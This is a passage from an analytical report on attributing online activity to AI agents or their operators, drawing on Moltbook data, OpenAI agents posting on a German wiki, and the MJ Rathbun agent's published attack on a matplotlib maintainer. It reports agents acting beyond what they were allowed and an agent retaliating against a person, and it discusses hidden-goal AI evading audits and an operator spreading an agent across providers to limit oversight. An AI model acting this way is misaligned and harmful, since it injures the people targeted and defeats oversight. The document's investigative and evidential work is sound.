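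This finding shows that fully automated accounts can have irregular timing, so a high coefficient alone can't establish that a person is involved. It doesn't directly contradict Li's figures, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts and studied only the busiest accounts.

The four-hour rhythm is also hard to find. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a study by Eziz in which the heartbeat did not show up reliably in posting patterns. In Li's own data, the median agent in the autonomous group posted 11.3 times a day, but an agent that posts once every four hours would post only six times. Many of these agents must have been on a faster schedule or posting more than once per check.

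A person can also affect when an agent posts without choosing any of the content. In the trial of OpenClaw agents by Shapira and colleagues, people sometimes restarted a failed job or triggered a heartbeat by hand. If an owner wakes an agent at odd hours, the timing of its posts shows human involvement, even though the agent may have decided what to write.

### The shutdown as a check

Li had no posts of known origin, so the method had to be checked another way. If people were prompting the irregular agents, those agents might post more advertising or more phrases that suggest a finished assignment, and their owners' X accounts might look newly made or disposable. Neither the content nor the owners' accounts had a significant association with timing. The strength of association was 0.04 for both, on a scale from 0 to 1.

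Li thinks this means the three signs measure different aspects of human involvement. They may, since someone can schedule advertisements or occasionally prompt an agent to write philosophy. But it's equally possible that one or more of the signs doesn't measure human involvement at all. Li accepts that the result can't support the timing method, so the main support has to come from a shutdown.

Researchers at the security firm Wiz had discovered that anyone could read Moltbook's database, including the keys that controlled its agents. The site went offline and reset every agent's login token when it returned on 3 February. Li reports that 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after its return had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li considers this independent evidence that timing reflects human involvement.

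The paper gives two conflicting accounts of which agents came back first after the outage. In one, people who were actively using their agents reconnected them first, while unattended agents stayed offline until their owners noticed the outage. In the other, scheduled agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people came back. Li uses the second account to explain why the autonomous share rose to 47.9 per cent between 3 and 6 February. If the reset applied to every agent, the second account can't be right. And if either kind of agent could have come back first, the order in which they returned is weak evidence of which ones were unattended.

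The length of the outage is also unclear. Li puts it at 44 hours, but the times given for its start and end are almost 68 hours apart. The paper's introduction dates the start one day later, which would give 44. On either date, the site should have been offline on 2 February, yet Li counts 101 comments from four accounts that day. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. Perhaps the site was only partly down, or some of the recorded times are wrong.

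A more serious problem is that the outage may have made agents look irregular. An account that posted before the outage and returned afterwards has a gap of about two or three days. As the fourth example in the table shows, such a gap can move a perfectly regular agent into the human-influenced group. Accounts that joined after the restart don't have this gap. If most of the accounts posting in the first six hours were returning ones, most would have looked irregular whether or not anyone was prompting them.

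Li mentions removing gaps of less than a second before the calculation, but not the gap caused by the outage. Anyone with the data could recalculate the coefficients without the outage, and Li has made the code and derived data available. If the early returners still looked much more irregular than everyone else, the shutdown would be stronger evidence for the method than it is now.

Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, relied extensively on AI tools for the analysis, and warns that errors may remain. A better test would need agents already known to be either directed by people or unattended. Researchers could run two hundred agents, have people prompt half, leave the rest alone, and ask someone who doesn't know which is which to sort them by timing. The results would show how often each kind of agent falls into each group, which investigators need to know to calculate a likelihood ratio.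 Nobody yet knows how much more probable a coefficient of 0.3 is for an unattended agent than for a person with a script.

### Where the viral themes began

Li also used keyword searches to find the earliest matching post or comment for each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous. The table shows how regularly each theme's first author posted and how much the theme's share of posts fell after the shutdown. A fall of 2.5 times, for example, means the share before the breach was 2.5 times the share after the restart.

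| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall after the restart | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.53 times | Probably started by people |
| Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans | Irregular | 2.88 times | Probably started by people |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.48 times | Probably started by people |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (0.88) | 7.22 times | Probably started by people |
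| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.93 times | Suggested by the site's instructions |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.55 times | Mixed evidence |

Li stresses that none of the themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, but only four of the first authors could be classified. If autonomous authors were as likely as others to start a theme, the chance that none of the four would come from the 15.3 per cent labelled autonomous is 0.847 to the fourth power, or about 51 per cent, so their absence is unsurprising.

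The declines after the restart aren't much better evidence. Li interprets them as a sign that people had been keeping the themes going, but attributes the large decline in "my human" to a disruption to the site's automated suggestions. Also, 474 of the 629 autonomous agents that Li identified in the first part of the study posted nothing in the later part, so a theme that these agents had kept going by themselves would have declined too.

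The keywords are also broad. The search for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness", and its earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thinks "an untrained system" is unlikely to produce such sophisticated content, but language models are trained on a lot of such writing and can easily combine the three subjects.

The better evidence that people shaped what the public saw of Moltbook doesn't depend on timing. Li cites Wiz's finding that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and 404 Media's report that outsiders could use the exposed database to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist. These findings are good reason to doubt the viral screenshots, but they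 don't show who wrote any particular post.

### Four accounts with a third of the comments

Li's evidence of coordination is much stronger than the evidence about autonomy. Four accounts, named EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4 per cent of those Li collected in the first part of the study. Nearly all of these comments appeared on 5 February. At least two of the four accounts commented on 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. After that day, their share of comments fell to 0.5 per cent.

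A single program that went down a list of posts, using one account after another, would explain why the four accounts flooded the site on the same day and then stopped, and why the gaps between their comments were short. Four unrelated agents that all followed the newest posts might also leave some comments close together, but that would not explain the shared burst well.

A search for repeated text would probably have missed the four accounts. On a scale where higher numbers mean more similar writing, comments within each account averaged 0.157, compared with 0.258 for ordinary commenters. Comments from different accounts were about as similar as comments from the same account. Li suggests that the operation used varied prompts or involved more than one operator, but concludes elsewhere in the paper that one person controlled all four accounts.

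The traces don't show whether that person was still involved on 5 February. The person may have watched the comments go out and then stopped them, or may equally have started a script, gone to bed and found the next morning that the site had stopped it. Li treats mechanical timing in posts as a sign that an agent is acting alone, but in these comments as a sign of a human operator. In both cases, the timing shows only that software was doing the posting.

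### Posts that are too fast for a person

Some comments follow one another too quickly for a person to have typed them. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosopher's study of agents on Moltbook, describes an agent called Dominus that posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, a rate of about 1,400 characters a second. Lewis argues that such timing can rule out "human puppeteering" in the agents studied.

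A very short gap between comments rules out a person typing each one as it appeared. But software can prepare several comments and submit them together, so the gap may not show how long each took to write. A person might also have told the agent beforehand which discussions to join and what position to take. Speed is therefore much weaker evidence about who directed the comments than about who submitted them.

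Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argue that nobody can determine from outside whether an individual post was autonomous. For any post an agent might write by itself, its operator could have privately instructed it to write the same thing, in the same community, at about the same time. An observer who sees only the text, time, community, votes and replies can't tell the two cases apart.

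If an agent responds to an unexpected event before a person could have written and sent an instruction, it probably acted alone. A slow response doesn't indicate whether a person was involved, since an agent can also be slow. Even a fast response doesn't rule out a standing instruction. If a ministry had told its agents to blame the water companies for any burst pipe, they could do so within seconds of a report and still be following the ministry's plan.

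A person could have dictated any given post, so certainty is impossible, but evidence can still show that dictation was unlikely. If an agent posted 400 comments overnight in twelve languages, an operator could have dictated every one, but few would bother. It is harder to rule out that the operator gave one general instruction at the start, and by this report's standard that may be enough to make the posts directed.

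Operators also sometimes reveal themselves. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched a sample of 370,737 Moltbook posts for text patterns and found that 26.8 per cent appeared to disclose private information, such as passwords, locations or the operator's identity. This method can produce false matches. The researchers note that such a leak suggests someone may have been directing the agent, but that the absence of a leak does not prove that no one was.

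### Who had posted on the wikis

In 2026, AI agents in company test runs posted on public websites where they were not meant to. Outsiders found it hard to tell whose agents they were.

The largest case was DseWiki, the German-language wiki for programmers that agents had used as a message board. According to Reuters, a group that included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents there in late August. They suspected OpenAI, and several kinds of evidence pointed to it.

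Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. But anyone can choose such a name, and a prankster or a rival might have reason to. According to TechSpot, the researchers also pointed to traffic from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Many companies besides OpenAI use Azure, so this traffic makes OpenAI a more probable source but is far from enough to identify it.

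TechSpot also lists page requests associated with ChatGPT and visits from addresses that OpenAI owned. The visits are the most informative of these traces. According to Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026), 13 addresses linked to OpenAI visited the wiki the day before the agents' activity fell sharply in June. A visit shows only that a person or program using the company's network opened the site. But if activity that has gone on for weeks nearly stops the day after a visit, the visitors may well have been able to stop it, and that ability is what defines an operator.

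Someone else could have happened to stop the agents at the same time, or a test could have ended as planned. TechSpot noted that nobody had independently confirmed the attribution. OpenAI's spokesperson first told Reuters that the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. On 5 September, after the report appeared, the company publicly called the "wiki incident" a case of misalignment, meaning that its AI had acted against human intentions. Nolan reports that the European Commission also confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI.

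OpenAI's statement was much stronger evidence of whose agents they were than the names or the Azure traffic, but it didn't independently establish who had chosen what the agents did. "Misalignment" is OpenAI's own description, and the company has an obvious interest in not appearing to have ordered something embarrassing. Von Arx, who had no such interest, told TechSpot it seemed "extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this". Together with the agents' assigned test questions, this makes the wiki posts look like the work of unattended agents.

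Attribution was much weaker for the sites researchers found next. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, gave his own agent the data from DseWiki and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. He belongs to a group of volunteers who say they have found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds were a handful of posts, and much of the activity had not been independently confirmed.

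Fortune (2026) reported that researchers believed OpenAI's agents were also behind the newly found incidents. But Axios reported in September that the volunteers hadn't traced most of the new sites to any company, and that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The volunteers could read what the agents had written but couldn't see who was running them.

The volunteers found the sites by searching for DseWiki's names, so the matching names can't count as separate evidence of a common source. Repeated phrases may come from the model rather than the operator, since thousands of customers run agents on the same commercial models. If a post appeared before the researchers published their findings, investigators can at least rule out an imitation of the report. To identify the operator, they would still need something like the site's server logs, the model company's records or an admission.

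### The traces compared

The table below shows which of the four explanations each trace helps to tell apart. "Possible" means the trace wouldn't be surprising, but there is no strong reason to expect it.

Activity without a break for sleep, which came up in the argument over MJ Rathbun, can come from software that a person directs, and so can posting faster than anyone could type. No trace visible from outside distinguishes an unattended agent from a system with a concealed goal. To tell them apart, investigators need the agent's files and access to the model so they can test it for hidden goals.

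| Trace | Directed operation | Unattended agent | Undirected process | Concealed-goal system | Pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts repeatedly act seconds apart, with no shared news source, scheduling tool or instruction file to explain it | Likely | Likely, if one agent or owner has several accounts | Unlikely | Likely, if it has several accounts | Undirected process from each of the others |
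| Similar wording or the same links | Likely | Possible | Likely, because people copy and models write alike | Possible | None reliably |
| Same machine or payment card | Likely | Likely, if one owner has several accounts | Unlikely | Likely, if it has several accounts | Undirected process from each of the others |
| Same large cloud company | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | None |
| Regular gaps between posts | Possible, with a script | Possible | Possible, where publishers schedule posts | Possible | None |
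| Irregular gaps between posts | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | None |
| Posts too fast for a person to type | Possible, with software | Possible | Possible, from ordinary bots | Possible | None; it rules out only typing by hand |
| Posting stops soon after visits from one company's own addresses | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Undirected process from each of the others |
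| A company confirms that the agents were its own | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Undirected process from each of the others |
| Instructions or work reports that set out the campaign | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Directed operation from each of the others |
| An agent's complete files show a task that the posts do not serve | Possible, if someone planted the aim in the model | Possible, if the agent drifted | Unlikely | Likely | Undirected process from each of the others; concealed-goal system from the other two only weakly |

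## Weighing rival explanations when no trace is decisive

Investigators who can't get an agent's files or its model have to judge from traces that fit several explanations. The case of MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on a software volunteer in February 2026, shows how much they can learn from such traces. Much of it happened in public, and the person behind the agent later gave an account that outsiders can't verify.

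### The rejected code and the attack

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. He had found a way to speed up a small part of it and wrote up the change as a practice task for newcomers. An account called crabby-rathbun submitted the change. By the agent's own measurements, it cut the running time of one operation by 36 per cent, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

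Shambaugh closed the submission because the task was for human contributors. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, and that the effort put into a teaching exercise is wasted on an AI agent. The maintainers later decided the speedup was too fragile to accept from anyone.

The agent then searched Shambaugh's past work and found that the project had accepted a 25 per cent speedup from him. It wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping, published it on its blog, and linked to it under the closed submission. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), described all this under the heading "Counterattack" and listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned. It ended with plans that included building a case for "AI contributor rights".

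Willison (2026) quotes Shambaugh describing the episode as an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". The supply chain is the shared software that other programs depend on, and the gatekeeper is the maintainer who decides what goes into it. The agent's post won some people over. By Shambaugh's informal count, about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to the agent's blog rather than to his own account. The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

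### Fifty-nine hours and an anonymous statement

For over a week, no outsider knew who ran the agent. Shambaugh reconstructed its activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, using a method Robert Lehmann had sent him. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, but the agent was often responding to other people, so he thought the plot mostly showed when Americans were awake.

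Shambaugh asked the agent's owner to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. They could prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. In mid-February, someone came forward and said they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched among models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator told it to schedule its own reminders, look for bugs, answer comments and keep a blog, which they could read instead of getting messages from it.

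The operator's own messages were short, such as "respond how you want". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. They said that when the agent reported the angry reactions, they only told it to act more professionally.

The operator's statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The line comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not". The slip is unfortunate because the statement is the only first-hand account of what the operator did. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator apologised to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had harmed him, but it remains unclear why they let the agent run for another six days.

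The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's persona. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, push back if humans or AIs tried to bully it, champion free speech, and not be an asshole. Nothing in the file mentions attacking anyone, and Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for getting a model past its safety training. Like OpenClaw's default version, the file invites the agent to rewrite it. The operator didn't know when two lines, "Don't stand down" and the one about free speech, had been added or changed.

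### Shambaugh's odds

| What may have happened | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence he gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without anyone ordering, reviewing or approving it | 75% | It worked for 59 hours without a break. Its research and long posts came too fast for a person. It said that corrective guidance came only afterwards. The instruction file fits its behaviour. Nobody took the attack down after the apology, and no other attack followed. |
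| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it happening and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward, and may have invented the statement and the file. They could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours, and may have wanted attention. |
| There was no agent, and a person wrote the attack or got it from a chatbot | 5% | No agent had done this before, and people were posing as bots on Moltbook. |

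Shambaugh's 75 per cent covers two versions, and he doesn't give separate odds for each. In one, the operator wrote a combative file and didn't think about where it might lead. In the other, the agent edited the file until it became combative. Misspelt lines such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest a human author, while other lines read more like a model's writing. He thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two.

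If there was no agent, a person chose the attack, which this report also counts as a directed operation. Shambaugh's odds are therefore 3 to 1 for an unattended agent over a directed operation. He gives no odds for a concealed goal, which seems reasonable, since the agent published its grievance, methods and plans.

The Moltbook evidence is weaker than he takes it to be. He cites an estimate that 54 per cent of activity there came from "humans masquerading as bots", though he adds that this might only reflect people prompting their agents. Li's figure is the share of classifiable agents that posted at irregular times, which doesn't measure how many people were posing as agents.

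Other observers were more cautious about the agent's independence. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but pointed out that an operator could easily prompt it and stay in full control. In the comments under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg argued that nobody can know an agent is autonomous without seeing the prompt. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026) lists the case with the word "allegedly". A commenter on Shambaugh's blog suspected that an operator was role-playing through the agent, because the attack seemed too different from its other posts.

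### An easy question and a hard one

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine evidence like this with what someone believed beforehand. In its odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer initially assigns a 50 per cent chance to a person typing, 25 per cent to an unattended agent and 25 per cent to a directed agent, and then learns about the 59 hours. The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works.

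| Who produced the activity | Chance before | Chance of seeing such a stretch if true | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person typing | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| An unattended agent | 25% | 54% | 59% |
| A directed agent | 25% | 36% | 40% |

With these numbers, software would produce such a stretch 45 per cent of the time, averaged across the two kinds, or 90 times as often as a person typing. Even odds between software and a person typing would therefore become 90 to 1 in favour of software. Someone who started at 10 to 1 in favour of a person typing would end at 9 to 1 in favour of software.

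But the stretch is weak evidence that the agent is unattended. An unattended agent is only 1.5 times as likely as a directed one to produce it, perhaps because a person giving directions sometimes pauses the agent to check on it. An observer who started at 4 to 1 in favour of a directed agent would still think direction more likely, at 8 to 3. One who started at 4 to 1 in favour of an unattended agent would end at 6 to 1.

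In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh told Weiss that someone could have steered the agent for part of the 59 hours, though clearly not all of them. The attack took only an hour or two of that time, and a person could have ordered it in one sentence.

Eight independent clues that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would turn even odds into about 26 to 1. Many of the items on Shambaugh's list don't help in this way, because they bear only on whether the posts came from software, which is already easy to answer. The speed of the posts, the style typical of AI writing and the use of GitHub's command-line tool all suggest software, but an agent directed by a person would show them too.

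Other pieces of evidence aren't independent of one another. The instruction file in the operator's statement matches the one in a post on the agent's blog, except that the blog version lacks the last few lines. Shambaugh counts the match as evidence for the operator's account. But the operator could publish on that blog, so both copies may have come from the same person. The agent's comment that guidance came only after the attack has a similar weakness, and it also seems to say the agent deployed itself. Shambaugh called the comment confused and advised against relying on it much.

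Press coverage doesn't necessarily supply independent evidence either. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Ars Technica withdrew its story about the case because AI had made up the quotations attributed to Shambaugh.

Odds of 3 to 1 may therefore be about right for someone who starts with no strong opinion. Slightly fewer than three independent clues would produce those odds if each clue multiplied them by 1.5. The starting odds matter as much as the clues, but the best general evidence about them is hard to apply here. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied rarely acted unless people asked them to, which would make a spontaneous attack by an ordinary agent less likely, but Rathbun's operator had explicitly told it to schedule almost everything itself.

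The rarity of such attacks is also weaker evidence against an unattended agent than it seems, since people heard of this agent because it attacked somebody. If one unattended agent in ten thousand would attack somebody in a given month, and thirty thousand were running, we should expect about three attacks that month. The same reasoning applies to operators who would order an attack, so we would need to know which of the two is more common, and nobody has counted either.

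### Who gains by saying the machine did it

The operator had an obvious reason to say that the agent had acted alone. One expert interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues used the phrase "accountability washing" for organisations presenting AI as beyond meaningful human control and so avoiding answering for it. Another compared an AI to a dog, because someone bitten by a dog will sue its owner. In Rathbun's case the victim couldn't sue the operator, because he could see the agent but not who was running it.

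An operator's motive to lie doesn't show that their denial is false, because an operator who really had left the agent alone would make the same denial and have the same reason to want people to believe it. A person who had ordered the attack would deny it almost as readily, so the denial has a likelihood ratio only a little above 1. Anonymity lowers the ratio further, because an anonymous person loses nothing if somebody later proves the statement false. An admission would be better evidence, though still imperfect, since a person might falsely claim to have built a dangerous machine to become famous.

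People also pretend to be machines. The Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" that toured Europe from the late eighteenth century, had a human player inside it. 404 Media notes that people posed as AI agents on Moltbook. Motives include attention and money. One or two hours after the Rathbun story became popular on the forum Hacker News, somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent. Shambaugh suspects it was created by opportunists with no connection to the operator, but a hoaxer could have made money in the same way.

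Software can also pose as a person, and the same account may give mixed signals. Nguyen and colleagues say Rathbun had a "human-passing" identity, which they attribute to OpenClaw's default settings rather than to a deliberate disguise by the operator. Yet Shambaugh could see from Rathbun's website that it called itself an agent. An account's description of itself is therefore poor evidence in either direction, because it is easy to write and both a hoaxer and an operator avoiding blame would choose the words "autonomous agent".

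### An AI that nobody can see

Rathbun's attack was open, so investigators had something to explain. A bolder hypothesis is that an AI with a hidden goal is already steering public opinion but hides too well for anyone to have noticed. The dead Internet theory has a similar structure. Its best-known text is a 2021 forum post by a user called IlluminatiPirate, who claimed that bots had displaced most human activity online and that the US government was using AI to deceive the whole world. In one later version, society has already collapsed and a hidden entity, perhaps an advanced AI, keeps people online so that they don't find out.

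The claim about bots can partly be checked by measurement. In 2016 the security firm Imperva examined visits to 100,000 websites and found that automated programs made 52 per cent of them. That figure doesn't show that bots write most of what people read, because it includes visits by search engines' crawlers. It is even weaker evidence of a government plot. If heavy bot traffic is about as likely without a plot as with one, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and a rise to 90 per cent wouldn't change that.

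In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), the philosopher Brian Keeley asked what makes some conspiracy theories unwarranted, given that real conspiracies happen. He observed that such theories rely heavily on "errant data", facts that the accepted account doesn't explain or that seem to contradict it. But any account of a complicated event leaves some facts like these. He also thought that as evidence for the theory keeps failing to appear, believers must suppose that more and more people and institutions are lying or deceived, until they distrust so much that they have little reason left to believe anything.

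A hidden AI would need fewer human accomplices to keep its secret than a government plot would, perhaps none, so part of Keeley's argument doesn't apply to it. But the list of people who must have failed to notice it still grows, and includes the company that runs the model, whoever pays for it, the platforms, the researchers who test models for hidden goals, and rival companies that would be eager to publish the discovery.

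A failed search should lower the odds of a hidden AI, so it is a mistake to explain each one away by saying that the AI hides. Suppose a search finds traces in 30 per cent of cases where a hidden AI is at work, and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of cases where there is none. Finding traces then multiplies the odds of a hidden AI by 15, and finding nothing multiplies them by 0.70 / 0.98, or about 0.71. After five independent searches that find nothing, the odds are less than a fifth of what they were.

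Someone who believes in a hidden AI can dismiss failed searches by saying that it would never leave traces. But then a search that did find traces couldn't support the theory either. If finding traces would make the theory more likely, finding none has to make it less likely, so a believer can't consistently treat their absence as proof of the AI's skill at hiding.

A good reply to all this, part of which Keeley made himself, is that conspirators, unlike stars and chemicals, try to mislead the people who study them. Real concealment leaves few traces, so it is unfair to dismiss a theory merely because its subject would be hard to catch. From 1956 the FBI ran a secret programme called COINTELPRO, which used planted stories and forged letters to disrupt political groups. The public learned of it only after burglars took files from an FBI office in 1971. Anyone who suspected the programme in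 1965 would have been right but would have had very little evidence.

One reply is that the 30 per cent in the example may be far too high. If a search would catch only one hidden AI in a hundred, finding nothing leaves the odds almost unchanged. Searches that rely only on an account's posts are about that weak, and some of the audits that researchers have run on planted goals did no better. But a weak search that finds nothing can't raise the odds, and Popper's warning against assuming that a planner must exist is a reason not to start with high odds. COINTELPRO was also well hidden from the public, but the FBI's own files recorded it. An AI that acts through other people's computers should leave records too, because those computers usually keep some record of what it was asked and what it did.

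### What a testable version would predict

The hypothesis is testable only if investigators specify an outcome, and what would count against the hypothesis, before they look at the evidence. For the water scare, the hypothesis could be that agents running on one particular model work to reduce trust in the water companies, whatever their owners want, and hide this from their owners. Several predictions follow from that version.

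Agents on the suspected model should turn against the water companies more often than agents doing the same jobs on other models, even when their owners don't know one another and disagree about politics. The effect should weaken when the developer retires the model, unless its replacement has the same aim. Retirement is a natural experiment because it changes the model for thousands of owners at about the same time, while the owners and the news stay much the same. If the posts continued unchanged after the agents switched to unrelated models, people would be a better explanation.

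But an ordinary bias would also disappear with the model, so passing this test wouldn't establish a goal. The hypothesis must also predict that the agents find another way to reduce trust when someone blocks the first one, and that they avoid revealing the aim to their owners when a truthful answer would expose it. Testers could check both predictions in copies of the agent that they control. If a few hundred well-designed trials showed neither behavior, someone who had accepted the predictions would have to give up this version of the hypothesis. They could still propose another model or a subtler aim, but they would have to state the new version's predictions in advance.

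### Evidence that could decide a case

The ranking below is for the question that is hardest to settle from outside, which is whether a person chose what the agent did.

| Rank | Evidence | What it could establish | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logs of the prompts sent to the model and its replies | Whether anyone ordered the act, and in what words | The company that runs the model, or only the operator if the model runs on their own machine |
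| 2 | The agent's instructions, their earlier versions, and the model itself | Whether the aim came from a person, from the agent's own edits or from the model | The operator has the files, and the developer has the model unless it is public |
| 3 | Controlled interruption | Whether the behaviour continues without the suspected person, or returns by another route | The operator, the hosting company or the platform can carry it out |
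| 4 | A verified confession | Who ran the agent and, with supporting records, what they told it | The operator |
| 5 | Payment records | Who paid | Banks, card companies, and the companies that sold the computing |

Logs come first because a third party records them at the time, before anyone has a reason to change the account. Rathbun's operator tried to limit what any one company could see, but this may have worked less well than the operator thought. OpenClaw puts the instruction files in the prompt, so the company whose model wrote the attack probably received the version of SOUL.md in use at the time, along with any order the operator had typed in the same session, and finding that one company would be enough.

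The agent's files could settle whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative lines, which is why Shambaugh asked for the file's history. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* explains that OpenClaw stores its data on the user's own machine, with no central server. The person who holds the best evidence therefore also has the most reason to change it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) proposes that agents keep detailed records linking each prompt to the decisions, tool calls and effects that followed. These would help only if the operator couldn't edit them, for instance because a copy went to someone else immediately. If investigators suspect a concealed goal, they would need to examine the model first, since the logs would show no order from anyone and couldn't explain why the agent acted.

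Researchers can carry out a controlled interruption even after the event by recreating it. They could give a hundred copies of an agent the published SOUL.md, have each submit the same code, and reject it in the same words. If thirty copies attacked the maintainer, the operator's story would be much easier to believe. If none did, the story would lose some support, though the researchers would have to guess which of the operator's several models had been running that night.

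To verify a confession, investigators would have to establish both that the person controlled Rathbun's accounts and that their description of what happened in February is true. Shambaugh's key could prove only the first. Payment records can identify a person for investigators to question or search, so they may be the first thing to ask for, but they don't show what that person told the AI to do.

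Shambaugh told Weiss that finding the operator would have required a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, then another to Google, and perhaps more after that. He has called for rules on identifying AI agents, tracing their ownership and making their operators liable, and for platforms to be required to enforce those rules. The laws that take effect around 2026 provide only parts of this.

From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act requires companies that build AI systems to ensure people know when they are talking to one. Nguyen and colleagues note disagreement over whether the Act covers open-source agents such as OpenClaw. Even if it does, the required label needn't name an operator, and Rathbun was already labelled as AI. The EU's Digital Services Act is more useful for the water case because it lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms on risks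 such as manipulation of public debate.

Criminal investigators have a stronger tool in the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from 18 August 2026. Authorities in one member state can order many online service providers in another to hand over data directly, normally within ten days. The regulation doesn't cover financial services, so payment records need a separate request. It also requires a criminal case, and a false but lawful campaign about tap water might never lead to one. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to tell the state about certain critical safety incidents. These include some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state's public-records law doesn't apply to the reports.

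None of these routes helps if the evidence is gone by the time an order arrives. Model companies often delete customers' prompts after a set period, and an operator can wipe a virtual machine in seconds. A victim's most urgent request is therefore for everyone who holds evidence to keep it. Shambaugh, for example, asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account.
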